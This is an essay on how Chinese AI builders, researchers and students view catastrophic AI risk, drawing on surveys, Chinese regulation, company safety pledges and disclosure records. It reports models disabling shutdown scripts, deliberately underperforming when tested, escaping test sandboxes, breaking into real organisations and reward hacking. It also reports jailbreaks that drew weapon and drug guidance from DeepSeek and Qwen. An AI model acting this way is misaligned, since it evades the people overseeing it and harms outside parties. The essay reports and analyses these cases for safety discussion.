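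Other appeals show a larger difference. AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists engineers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories of an international appeal that Zeng also supports. More than 1,300 employees of American companies signed the July 2026 letter. The known signatories from Chinese companies are a few senior people, half of them from Z.ai. Ordinary engineers in China may disagree with the warnings, fear the consequences of signing, or never have seen an appeal addressed to them.

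## What surveys show about researchers, students and the public

Surveys can reveal beliefs that visits and open letters miss, because someone who would never sign a public warning about AI may still answer a confidential questionnaire. The best-known surveys cover the general public and find Chinese people far more optimistic about AI than Americans. But in surveys of AI researchers, who are much closer to building models, those who studied in Asia are no less likely than those who studied in North America to think very powerful AI could be disastrous, and they expect it sooner.

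### Researchers who publish at AI conferences

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which it calls high-level machine intelligence. This definition is stricter than most people's idea of AGI, because it covers physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper.

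Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) ran the first survey in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacting 1,634 authors and receiving 352 replies. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Respondents who had been undergraduates in China gave a 50% chance of such machines within 28 years, by 2044, while those who had been undergraduates in the United States gave the same chance within 76 years, by 2092.

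Differences in age or reputation don't explain the gap between regions. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of each respondent's waiting time, controlling for seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia was 1.05, which means North American waiting times were e^1.05, or about 2.9, times as long as Asian ones. The coefficient for Europe was 0.52, which means European waiting times were about 1.7 times as long as Asian ones.

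This result conflicts with the idea that Chinese researchers have always thought AGI was remote, since the Chinese group's predicted dates were 48 years earlier than the American group's. It also suggests that people can expect powerful AI soon without being alarmed about it. The engineers who told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that the danger looked distant may have been expressing a newer view, or may have been talking about danger rather than AGI.

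The Chinese figure comes from few people, however. Only 259 people answered this question, and about 30% of the survey's respondents had studied in Asia, so probably about 80 of the answers came from Asia and fewer from China. Many of the Asian respondents were working or studying outside Asia by 2016, and some may now be builders in California.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When asked about particular jobs, respondents from Asia expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 109 years, and those from North America in 124. Taken literally, the Asian group's answers mean that machines would beat people at every task within about 30 years but would need another 79 to replace AI researchers. Recursive self-improvement depends on automating AI research, which both groups thought was more than a century away.

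In another survey, Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields expected "strong AI" much later. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report that the Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng Yi runs in Beijing, used the term to cover human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence. About 76% of respondents thought strong AI was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050, and around 90% expected it only after 2120. The two surveys' results don't strictly conflict, because superintelligence might take longer than the machines AI Impacts describes. Still, the authors who answered in 2016 may have been unusual among Chinese researchers.

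AI Impacts repeated its survey on a much larger scale in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, from 15% of those contacted. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. The 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the Asian group expected it significantly sooner than the North American group in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In these comparisons, "Asia" includes countries such as India, Japan and South Korea as well as China.

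Grace and colleagues also asked in 2023 how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. The difference is smaller than it looks because people tend to answer in round numbers. Among all respondents, between 41% and 51% answered 10% or more, depending on the exact question. A median of 10% requires about half to do so, so a small shift in opinion could move a group's median from 5% to 10%.

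In another question, respondents assigned probabilities to five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was 5% in both the Asian and North American groups. The median for "extremely good" outcomes was 15% in the Asian group and 10% in the North American group.

To the extent that researchers from Asia are representative of those in China, this is evidence against the first of the four statements, that Chinese builders believe the risk is small or distant. If researchers from Asia give extinction at least as high a probability as Americans do when they answer confidentially, their puzzled looks and silence in front of visitors like Lambert are more likely to come from tact, or from a narrow view of their job, than from confidence that nothing will go wrong.

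Seeing a problem as important but leaving it to others is common outside China too. In 2023, 54% of respondents worldwide called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other AI problems. They were also divided about the pace of progress over the next five years, with no majority for slowing down: 35% would have felt most optimistic if progress were slower, 38% if it were faster and 27% if it stayed the same.

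Respondents who had thought a lot about extinction gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. If thinking causes the worry, the young researchers who had never considered Lambert's questions could become more concerned once they did. The median was 5% both for respondents in industry and for those at universities.

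AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers analysed answers from 1,580 authors. Worldwide, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2047 to 2042. The median probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe had risen from 5% to 10%, the same as the Asian median a year earlier. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the expected date was 2098.

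These answers predate DeepSeek's R1 and the Hugging Face attack. The sample also probably includes too few people from frontier companies, because AI Impacts draws it from conferences where those companies now publish less. This may be less of a problem in China, where many of the people who train models are still doctoral students. But AI Impacts did not design its surveys to compare the two countries' builders.

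### Students at two elite universities

Many of China's future AI builders study at Tsinghua and Peking University, and some students there already work in labs. Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024 through the universities' "Treehole" forums. Only current students can enter the forums, and each respondent was paid between 3 and 20 yuan. Many respondents will never train an AI model, because the forums are open to students of every subject.

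Of the students surveyed, 80% agreed that AI "will do more good than harm for society" and 7.5% disagreed. Men were more likely to agree than women (83% compared with 76%). When asked whether the Chinese government should regulate AI, 85% of students agreed and 6% disagreed. Corvino and Li compared the students' answers with those of American adults, mostly using 2023 polls by the research group Rethink Priorities and the polling firm YouGov.

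| Question | Students in Beijing | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities); 58–61% for, 19–23% against (YouGov) |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% for, 6% against | 70% for, 21% against (Rethink Priorities) |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction (YouGov) |
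| Where does AI rank among possible causes of extinction? | Last | Last (Rethink Priorities) |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| How much do you worry about AI's effects on your daily life? | 49% somewhat or not at all | 72% little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |

The students were less worried about extinction than the Americans YouGov surveyed, but more likely to worry about AI in their own lives. They ranked misaligned AI last as a cause of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last, so the students' ranking does not by itself suggest Chinese complacency.

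Comparing elite students in their late teens and twenties with a country's general adult population can also mislead, because young people who expect AI to help their careers may be optimistic about it in any country. The two groups also answered about a year apart, and some of the questions differed. For example, Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about AI's threat to the human race but reported the answers as agreement and disagreement. The American figure measures how likely people thought extinction was.

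The students Corvino and Li surveyed thought AI was less likely than nuclear war to end humanity, but extinction was still one of their main concerns about AI. When asked which risks of AI concerned them most, students gave surveillance and loss of privacy the most first choices (27%), followed by existential risk. When the researchers also counted lower choices, misinformation moved ahead of existential risk.

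Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking University students to think AI would surpass human intelligence, although Tsinghua focuses more on science and its students said they knew more about AI. Knowing more about AI may make people more aware of its limits. But the survey dates from April 2024, when the models were far weaker, and the students who know the most about AI have since had the most reason to change their minds.

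### The general public

In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 69% of respondents in China said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to The Star. In a 2022 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese share was the highest of any country polled. The lower Chinese figure in 2025 doesn't show that optimism has fallen, because the firms used different samples and questions. Corvino and Li write that polls in the West generally find more worry about AI's dangers than enthusiasm for its benefits.

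People in the two countries may be thinking of different things when they answer. In China, "AI" may bring to mind a driverless taxi, a medical chatbot that saves a wait at the hospital, or an assistant that compares shoes in a shopping app. Most of the leading models there are free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told the New York Times that people see these uses as helpful, while unemployment and inequality still feel remote. Someone who thinks these products do more good than harm may not have considered a system that could escape human control.

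The rapid modernisation of recent decades may also make people more optimistic about technology in general. But the public's optimism is weak evidence of what builders think, since builders know the technology far better and their careers depend on it. The AI Impacts results suggest that researchers from Asia don't share the public's relative lack of concern.

### Optimists who want strict rules

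Most of the Beijing students must have been both optimistic about AI and in favor of regulating it. About 80% expected more good than harm, and 85.3% wanted regulation. Even if all the students who did not support regulation were optimists, at least about 65% of the whole group held both views. Corvino and Li write that optimists in other countries tend to want less regulation.

Since 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and 35.2% supported a six-month pause in developing large systems, at least 15% held both views. The true overlap could be much larger, but finding it would require each student's answers to both questions.

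A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want strict rules, because rules could improve the result. Wei, a hypothetical student, thinks that AI without rules would bring 100 units of benefit and 40 of harm. She expects strict rules to reduce the benefit by 10 units and the harm by 30, leaving 90 units of benefit and 10 of harm. She thinks AI does more good than harm either way, but she wants the rules because they raise the net benefit from 60 to 80.

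Trust in regulation can also explain optimism about AI. In the New York Times article that ran in The Star, some Chinese parents said they let their children use AI toys and educational tools because they believed the government would not permit the models to produce anything harmful. If they lost confidence in the government's controls, they might become less optimistic about AI. The researchers who spoke to Kevin Xu expressed similar trust, telling him that the state should keep AI safe and was able to do so.

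Support for regulation falls when the proposed rule becomes more specific or restrictive. In a Center for Long-term AI survey reported by Corvino and Li, 90.8% of Chinese respondents said every large AI model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Only 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, although Zeng Yi, whose centre ran the survey, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Only 5.7% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models.

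Americans also support regulation in general more than a specific form of it. In a November 2022 poll by Harris and the research organisation MITRE, 82% wanted AI regulation, but two months later a Monmouth University poll found only 55% in favour of a federal agency for AI like the one that regulates drugs. We therefore cannot assume that the 85% of Beijing students who wanted regulation would support any particular restriction on frontier models.

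### Reasons to doubt the answers

Chinese respondents may answer political questions cautiously. The Beijing students answered anonymously, but they had to give the researchers their WeChat IDs to be paid, and some may have worried about who would see their answers. Corvino and Li think this most likely affected the questions on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where most students gave answers that matched official policy. For example, 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without such cooperation.

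The students' answers on surveillance suggest that caution did not determine every response, because the Chinese state uses AI extensively for surveillance and a nervous respondent could easily have chosen misinformation or inequality instead. The 85% support for government regulation of AI is harder to interpret, because the survey does not show how many would say the same about any other technology. If 85% also wanted the government to regulate video games, the result would reflect their view of government more than their view of AI.

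Chinese respondents may be sincerely optimistic in polls partly because they have seen less bad news about AI than Americans have. According to The Star, Chinese censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites' resistance to machines.

Key terms are also hard to translate. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used a Chinese phrase meaning "frontier AI", which describes the most advanced systems rather than their effect on society. The Chinese term for AGI has changed meaning since 2017, and "strong AI" combines ideas that many researchers separate. AI Impacts reduces this problem by defining high-level machine intelligence in the question, but its respondents' forecasts for tasks and for occupations were still decades apart.

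Wording can matter even more when people estimate small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. If a Chinese poll and an American one use different wording, comparing them can therefore suggest a difference in opinion that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

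The samples may also be unrepresentative. International polls often recruit respondents online, which in China tends to leave out older and rural people. The student survey covered only people who visited the forums over three days and chose to answer. AI Impacts compared people who replied to its surveys with people who did not and found no large bias in observable characteristics such as seniority and region, but it could not check whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

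None of these surveys took its sample from the staff of Chinese labs. Researchers could compare AI builders more directly by giving the same confidential survey to people who train models at, say, Moonshot and Anthropic, and recording where they work as well as where they studied. They would also need to ask separately how likely respondents think a catastrophe is and who they think should prevent one.

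## What Chinese companies do about safety

A company in China has to test a new AI model and register it with the government before offering it to the public. American companies need no such approval. The required tests mostly cover what a model tells its users, and much less what it could help someone do.

### What the law requires before a release

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in 2023. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express (*Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*) that they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company may have to file its service with regulators and assess its security before launch. It must also follow rules on how it collects and labels training data, and regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms.

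Under a 2024 technical document, assessors test a model by asking it at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The first risks listed are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination and violations of privacy. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that the rules mainly target fake videos of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on chatbots and harm to children.

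A company that meets these rules has filters that block certain answers and staff who test its models, and it could use both to guard against more dangerous requests. But no law requires it to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The European code of practice asks its signatories to examine that danger.

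The register also has gaps. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings submitted up to November 2025 and found that they list model families rather than individual versions. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and its much stronger reasoning model, R1, share one entry. The register leaves out models that a company uses only internally, although a lab's staff are usually the first to use its most capable model.

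Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment argues that in 2026 Beijing moved from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A policy issued that May names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also reports that officials are drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world.

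### What the Governance Framework says about loss of control

TC260, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Companies helped write the 2026 edition, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from open models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this remedy unsatisfying but thought it significant that the document acknowledged the risk.

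The 2026 edition deals with loss of control at length. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape their control. It lists ways a model might behave while pursuing a goal, including acquiring computer permissions without authorisation, deceiving the people who test it, hiding its abilities and refusing instructions. It then gives three reported examples:

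- Some models disabled the script that would have shut them down.
- Some models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse.
- Some models broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to improve their scores.

The third example matches the attack on Hugging Face, though the committee doesn't name a company. Most of this could come from an American lab's safety document, but not the passages where the committee calls promoting innovation the first priority and counts foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk.

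The framework is only guidance. It asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao points out that it gives outside evaluators no right of access during that time. The government has described the danger without requiring companies to test for it. The researchers Xu spoke to said they relied on the state to keep AI safe, but the state still leaves companies like theirs to do much of the testing for the dangers that most worry Amodei.

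### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks defining which levels of risk were intolerable and how they would keep their models below them. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the World AI Conference of July 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Signatories from other countries complied unevenly.

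Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about their safety measures. An industry alliance belonging to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, organised the pledge. At the 2025 conference the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the second version.

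The most detailed Chinese framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each major danger. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk that no developer should accept. The dangers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The lab also published test results, which the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not done in the form they promised.

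Companies have been slower to follow. In December 2025 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. A company can also keep its framework private, and the developer of hacking-prone agents whom the April visitors met may have done so.

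The leading American companies have published safety frameworks but have since weakened them. In July 2026 outside reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified levels of danger. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that has never published a threshold avoids this criticism, but it also gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

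### How often Chinese companies publish results

Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted models instead of companies and found a much lower share. It examined 857 releases since 2021 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Only 31 of the releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those 31 had one by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

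The two counts are compatible because one counts companies and the other counts releases. A lab that publishes safety results for its main model but not for nine smaller versions would pass in the first and score only 10% in the second. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes, and 116 of the 857 releases were research models, not products, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Its count also goes back to 2021, when models were too weak to pose most of the dangers that now worry builders.

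SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it stated a finding about something like harmful answers, privacy or dangerous abilities, not if it gave a general assurance. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it evaluates safety, attacks its own models in tests and manages risk internally. SemiAnalysis would not count this because a reader can't check it against a particular model. It warned that a company may have run tests without publishing the results, and it warned against using the figures to rank the companies' safety.

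SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare with the 3.6%, so the number is not evidence that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. The stronger finding from SemiAnalysis is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of the most serious dangers: hacking, biological risk and loss of control. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

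American reporting is uneven too. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* summarises Stanford's AI Index, which tracks whether labs report results on a common set of tests for safety, fairness and similar qualities. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of these tests. American labs write a lot about safety but often use their own tests, which makes their models hard to compare even with each other.

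### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade AI companies twice a year. The December 2025 edition used six criteria:

1. Risk assessment: does the company test for dangerous abilities?
2. Current harms: how does it deal with harm that its models could do now?
3. Safety frameworks: has it published rules for handling known and new risks?
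4. Existential safety: does it have a concrete plan for controlling AI more capable than people?
5. Governance and accountability: can anyone hold it to its promises?
6. Information sharing: how much does it tell outsiders?

In that edition, no company scored above the C range. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all scored in the D range, and Alibaba Cloud was lowest with a D-minus. Every company did very badly on existential safety.

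The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covered nine companies, again in six areas. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with xAI in seventh place and Mistral last. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud must therefore have finished above both xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a European one.

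These results support the idea that the top few American labs do more about safety than Chinese ones, but they don't support a simple ranking by country. Europe has the strictest published rules on frontier models, yet its best-known developer came last.

The index also favours companies that organise and publish safety work in the American way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes 34 questions for companies, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. A Chinese company might test its models carefully and still lose marks because it has no such policy or has not published it. The reviewers tried to allow for differences in law by giving Chinese companies credit for binding rules on content labels and incident reports, which they thought made those companies more accountable in some ways than Western ones.

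Even so, the criteria reflect more than American preferences. A policy that protects employees who report a danger would be useful in Hangzhou as well as San Francisco. In its framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory asks for tests and thresholds much like those in American documents, so Chinese experts value them too.

### What outside testers found

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a Chinese model without its developer's permission, so published company reports are not the only evidence.

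In 2025 researchers at the China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give detailed guidance on making drugs, poisons and explosives, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. People had used the trick that worked on Qwen on ChatGPT three years earlier, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one such prompt. A few conversations are not a measured comparison, but DeepSeek's own technical papers show that people could trick its model up to three times as often as equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

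DeepSeek and Alibaba both operate under the registration rules, so approval in China doesn't guarantee that a model will resist misuse. Disclosure is also different from safety, since DeepSeek became more transparent by publishing its figure but looked less safe as a result.

Chinese institutions have done some of the broadest safety testing. Import AI describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of about 20 Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Claude and GPT. The researchers found some risk that the models would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and early signs of deception and the ability to self-replicate. Models trained to reason were generally more capable and, partly as a result, less safe. These findings resemble those of Western labs, which makes it harder to argue that the dangers are an American preoccupation with no technical basis.

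CAICT tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found high risks, but most of its published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity may help persuade companies to take part, but it also prevents customers from using the results to choose a safer model and protects the company with the worst results from embarrassment.

The Standard reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a closed environment during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. The month before, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked a real company. The two incidents show that the problem of models evading test restrictions had reached Chinese models about as soon as American ones, even though Chinese models lag in general ability. They can't show which country's models are easier to control, because there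 is only one incident from each and the two differ in severity.

Concordia AI runs its own platform for testing frontier models. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5 compared

The differences in disclosure are clearer in two releases. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. GLM-5.3 and the Mythos models are all unusually good at hacking.

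Z.ai was fairly open about its model's hacking ability. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stage of training. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the scores, including 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai said that the model and security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real open-source projects. It also explained how it ran the tests, which, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, used Anthropic's Claude Code as the software environment.

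Anthropic has published its own ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3's 12% is far below Z.ai's 54.4%, but Anthropic counted only complete attacks, and the two companies were probably measuring different things. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants limits on open weights, so it has a motive to stress the danger. But it had less reason to invent these figures, because they show a Chinese rival almost matching one of its own most powerful models.

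On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic wrote in its system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Because Anthropic published this judgement, readers can dispute it. SemiAnalysis reviewed releases up to 15 September and found no Chinese frontier model with public tests for all three major dangers, which are hacking, biological risk and loss of control. Z.ai published hacking results for GLM-5.3, so it must have left out at least one of the other two.

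The most important American disclosure about loss of control came seven weeks after the system card. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. A reader who relied on the system card alone would have missed these incidents.

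The companies also limit access differently. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights.

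The delay shows that Z.ai was willing to give up some time for safety, as OpenAI did with its longer pauses in training. But its safeguards offered limited protection. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those systems. The refusal training remains, but Anthropic's researchers found that they could weaken the refusals while the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

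### Open weights as a safety measure and a risk

Supporters of open weights can point to the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse what they had done, and the more restricted American models proved less useful for this work. Outsiders can also study an open model more deeply than a closed one because they can examine its parameters as well as its answers.

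In its 2026 framework, TC260 complains that outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safeguards. It also notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy.

Outside study is therefore most valuable before the weights are public. Z.ai did this on a small scale during its two weeks with selected partners. A longer period in which testers published their findings before the release would keep most of the benefits of openness and still let the company change its mind.

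### Why disclosure is a poor measure of safety

OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the longest safety documents in the industry, but these did not prevent their models from attacking other organisations in 2026. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express. Chinese companies have disclosed nothing as serious, so someone might conclude that their models are safer.

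That conclusion is premature because companies and governments decide which incidents the public hears about. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Suppose a Chinese lab and an American lab each have three serious incidents in a year. If the American lab publishes two and the Chinese lab reports all three only to its government, the public record will show two American incidents and no Chinese ones.

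Disclosure also depends on what officials allow, so a Chinese builder that wanted to be more open might not be free to do so. Z.ai had built a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 found, and said it included only flaws that were already public. It later removed the list from its website and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

Chinese labs disclose some safety information in technical papers. Colville finds that the labs describe agents that misused network access or crashed the company's own systems, but none that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside organisation. The labs also discuss reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". OpenAI named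 the same problem as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Because the Qwen paper is about training better coding agents, someone counting safety reports could easily miss it.

Disclosure can still help other developers make their models safer. Rivals and regulators learned what to look for from the American companies' reports, and by September TC260 was warning Chinese developers about models that break out of tests to improve their scores. If a Chinese lab had seen this behaviour first and told only the authorities, developers elsewhere might have had to discover it for themselves.

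## Why many Chinese builders say little about catastrophe

Observers usually give one or more of six reasons why Chinese builders say little about catastrophe: distance from the frontier, political limits, commercial pressure, culture, a lack of institutions that support the subject, and distrust of the Americans who raise it. All six sound plausible, so it helps to ask what we would see if each were true.

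Any explanation has to fit three facts. Some company heads, such as Zhang Peng of Z.ai, have signed warnings. China's state-backed labs say more about loss of control than its companies do. AI researchers who studied in Asia give human extinction at least as high a probability as those who studied in North America.

### Distance from the frontier

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese builders are calm mainly because they expect the dangerous period to come late. He writes that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe any runaway acceleration is a long way off. The engineers in Mint who thought an existential threat was distant gave nearly the same reason.

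Martin Chorzempa gave Thompson a different reason. He said Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American labs' work on alignment and security. A builder who thinks this may consider the danger serious but expect American labs to find a solution before her own models need it.

That is a reasonable hope for some safety methods. A Chinese lab can read a paper on training a model to refuse dangerous requests and then repeat the training. But it can't copy a method that an American company keeps secret, or a solution to alignment if the Americans fail to find one. Anthropic controls who uses its best hacking models, which a lab that publishes its weights can't do.

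If Chinese builders say little about catastrophe because they trail American companies, they should worry more as the gap closes. The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, partly tests this. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that some people in China called it a "reverse DeepSeek" moment because it reminded them that American companies were still ahead. The head of China's main security agency warned that adversaries could now use AI to attack critical infrastructure, pointing to recent American models. Then an American security company built an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. Chinese officials have since drafted a law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code, according to NDTV.

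Much of this was fear of an American weapon. Stan (2026) wrote in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China was privately afraid of one closed model that it could not use. Beijing responded by pushing Chinese companies to match it. People who fear losing a race will want to speed up, rather than slow down as they might if they feared losing control of AI. Chan also sees some official concern about control. A senior official at the internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American models that had broken out of their tests.

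Z.ai's behaviour fits the distance explanation better. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons when the model's hacking ability approached that of Mythos. But Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, when his company's models were far weaker, so Z.ai's leaders were concerned well before its models came near the frontier.

American history is a bigger problem for this explanation. In 2015, when Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, no lab had a model as capable as those Chinese companies now give away. Distance from dangerous AI is therefore not enough to keep builders quiet. It may explain why nothing has forced Chinese builders to think about catastrophe, but some Americans thought about it without being forced to.

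### Fear of speaking, and leaving it to the state

Builders may say little about catastrophe because they are afraid to say what they think. They may also see the subject as the government's responsibility, in which case they may never have formed an opinion about it. People often treat these two explanations as one.

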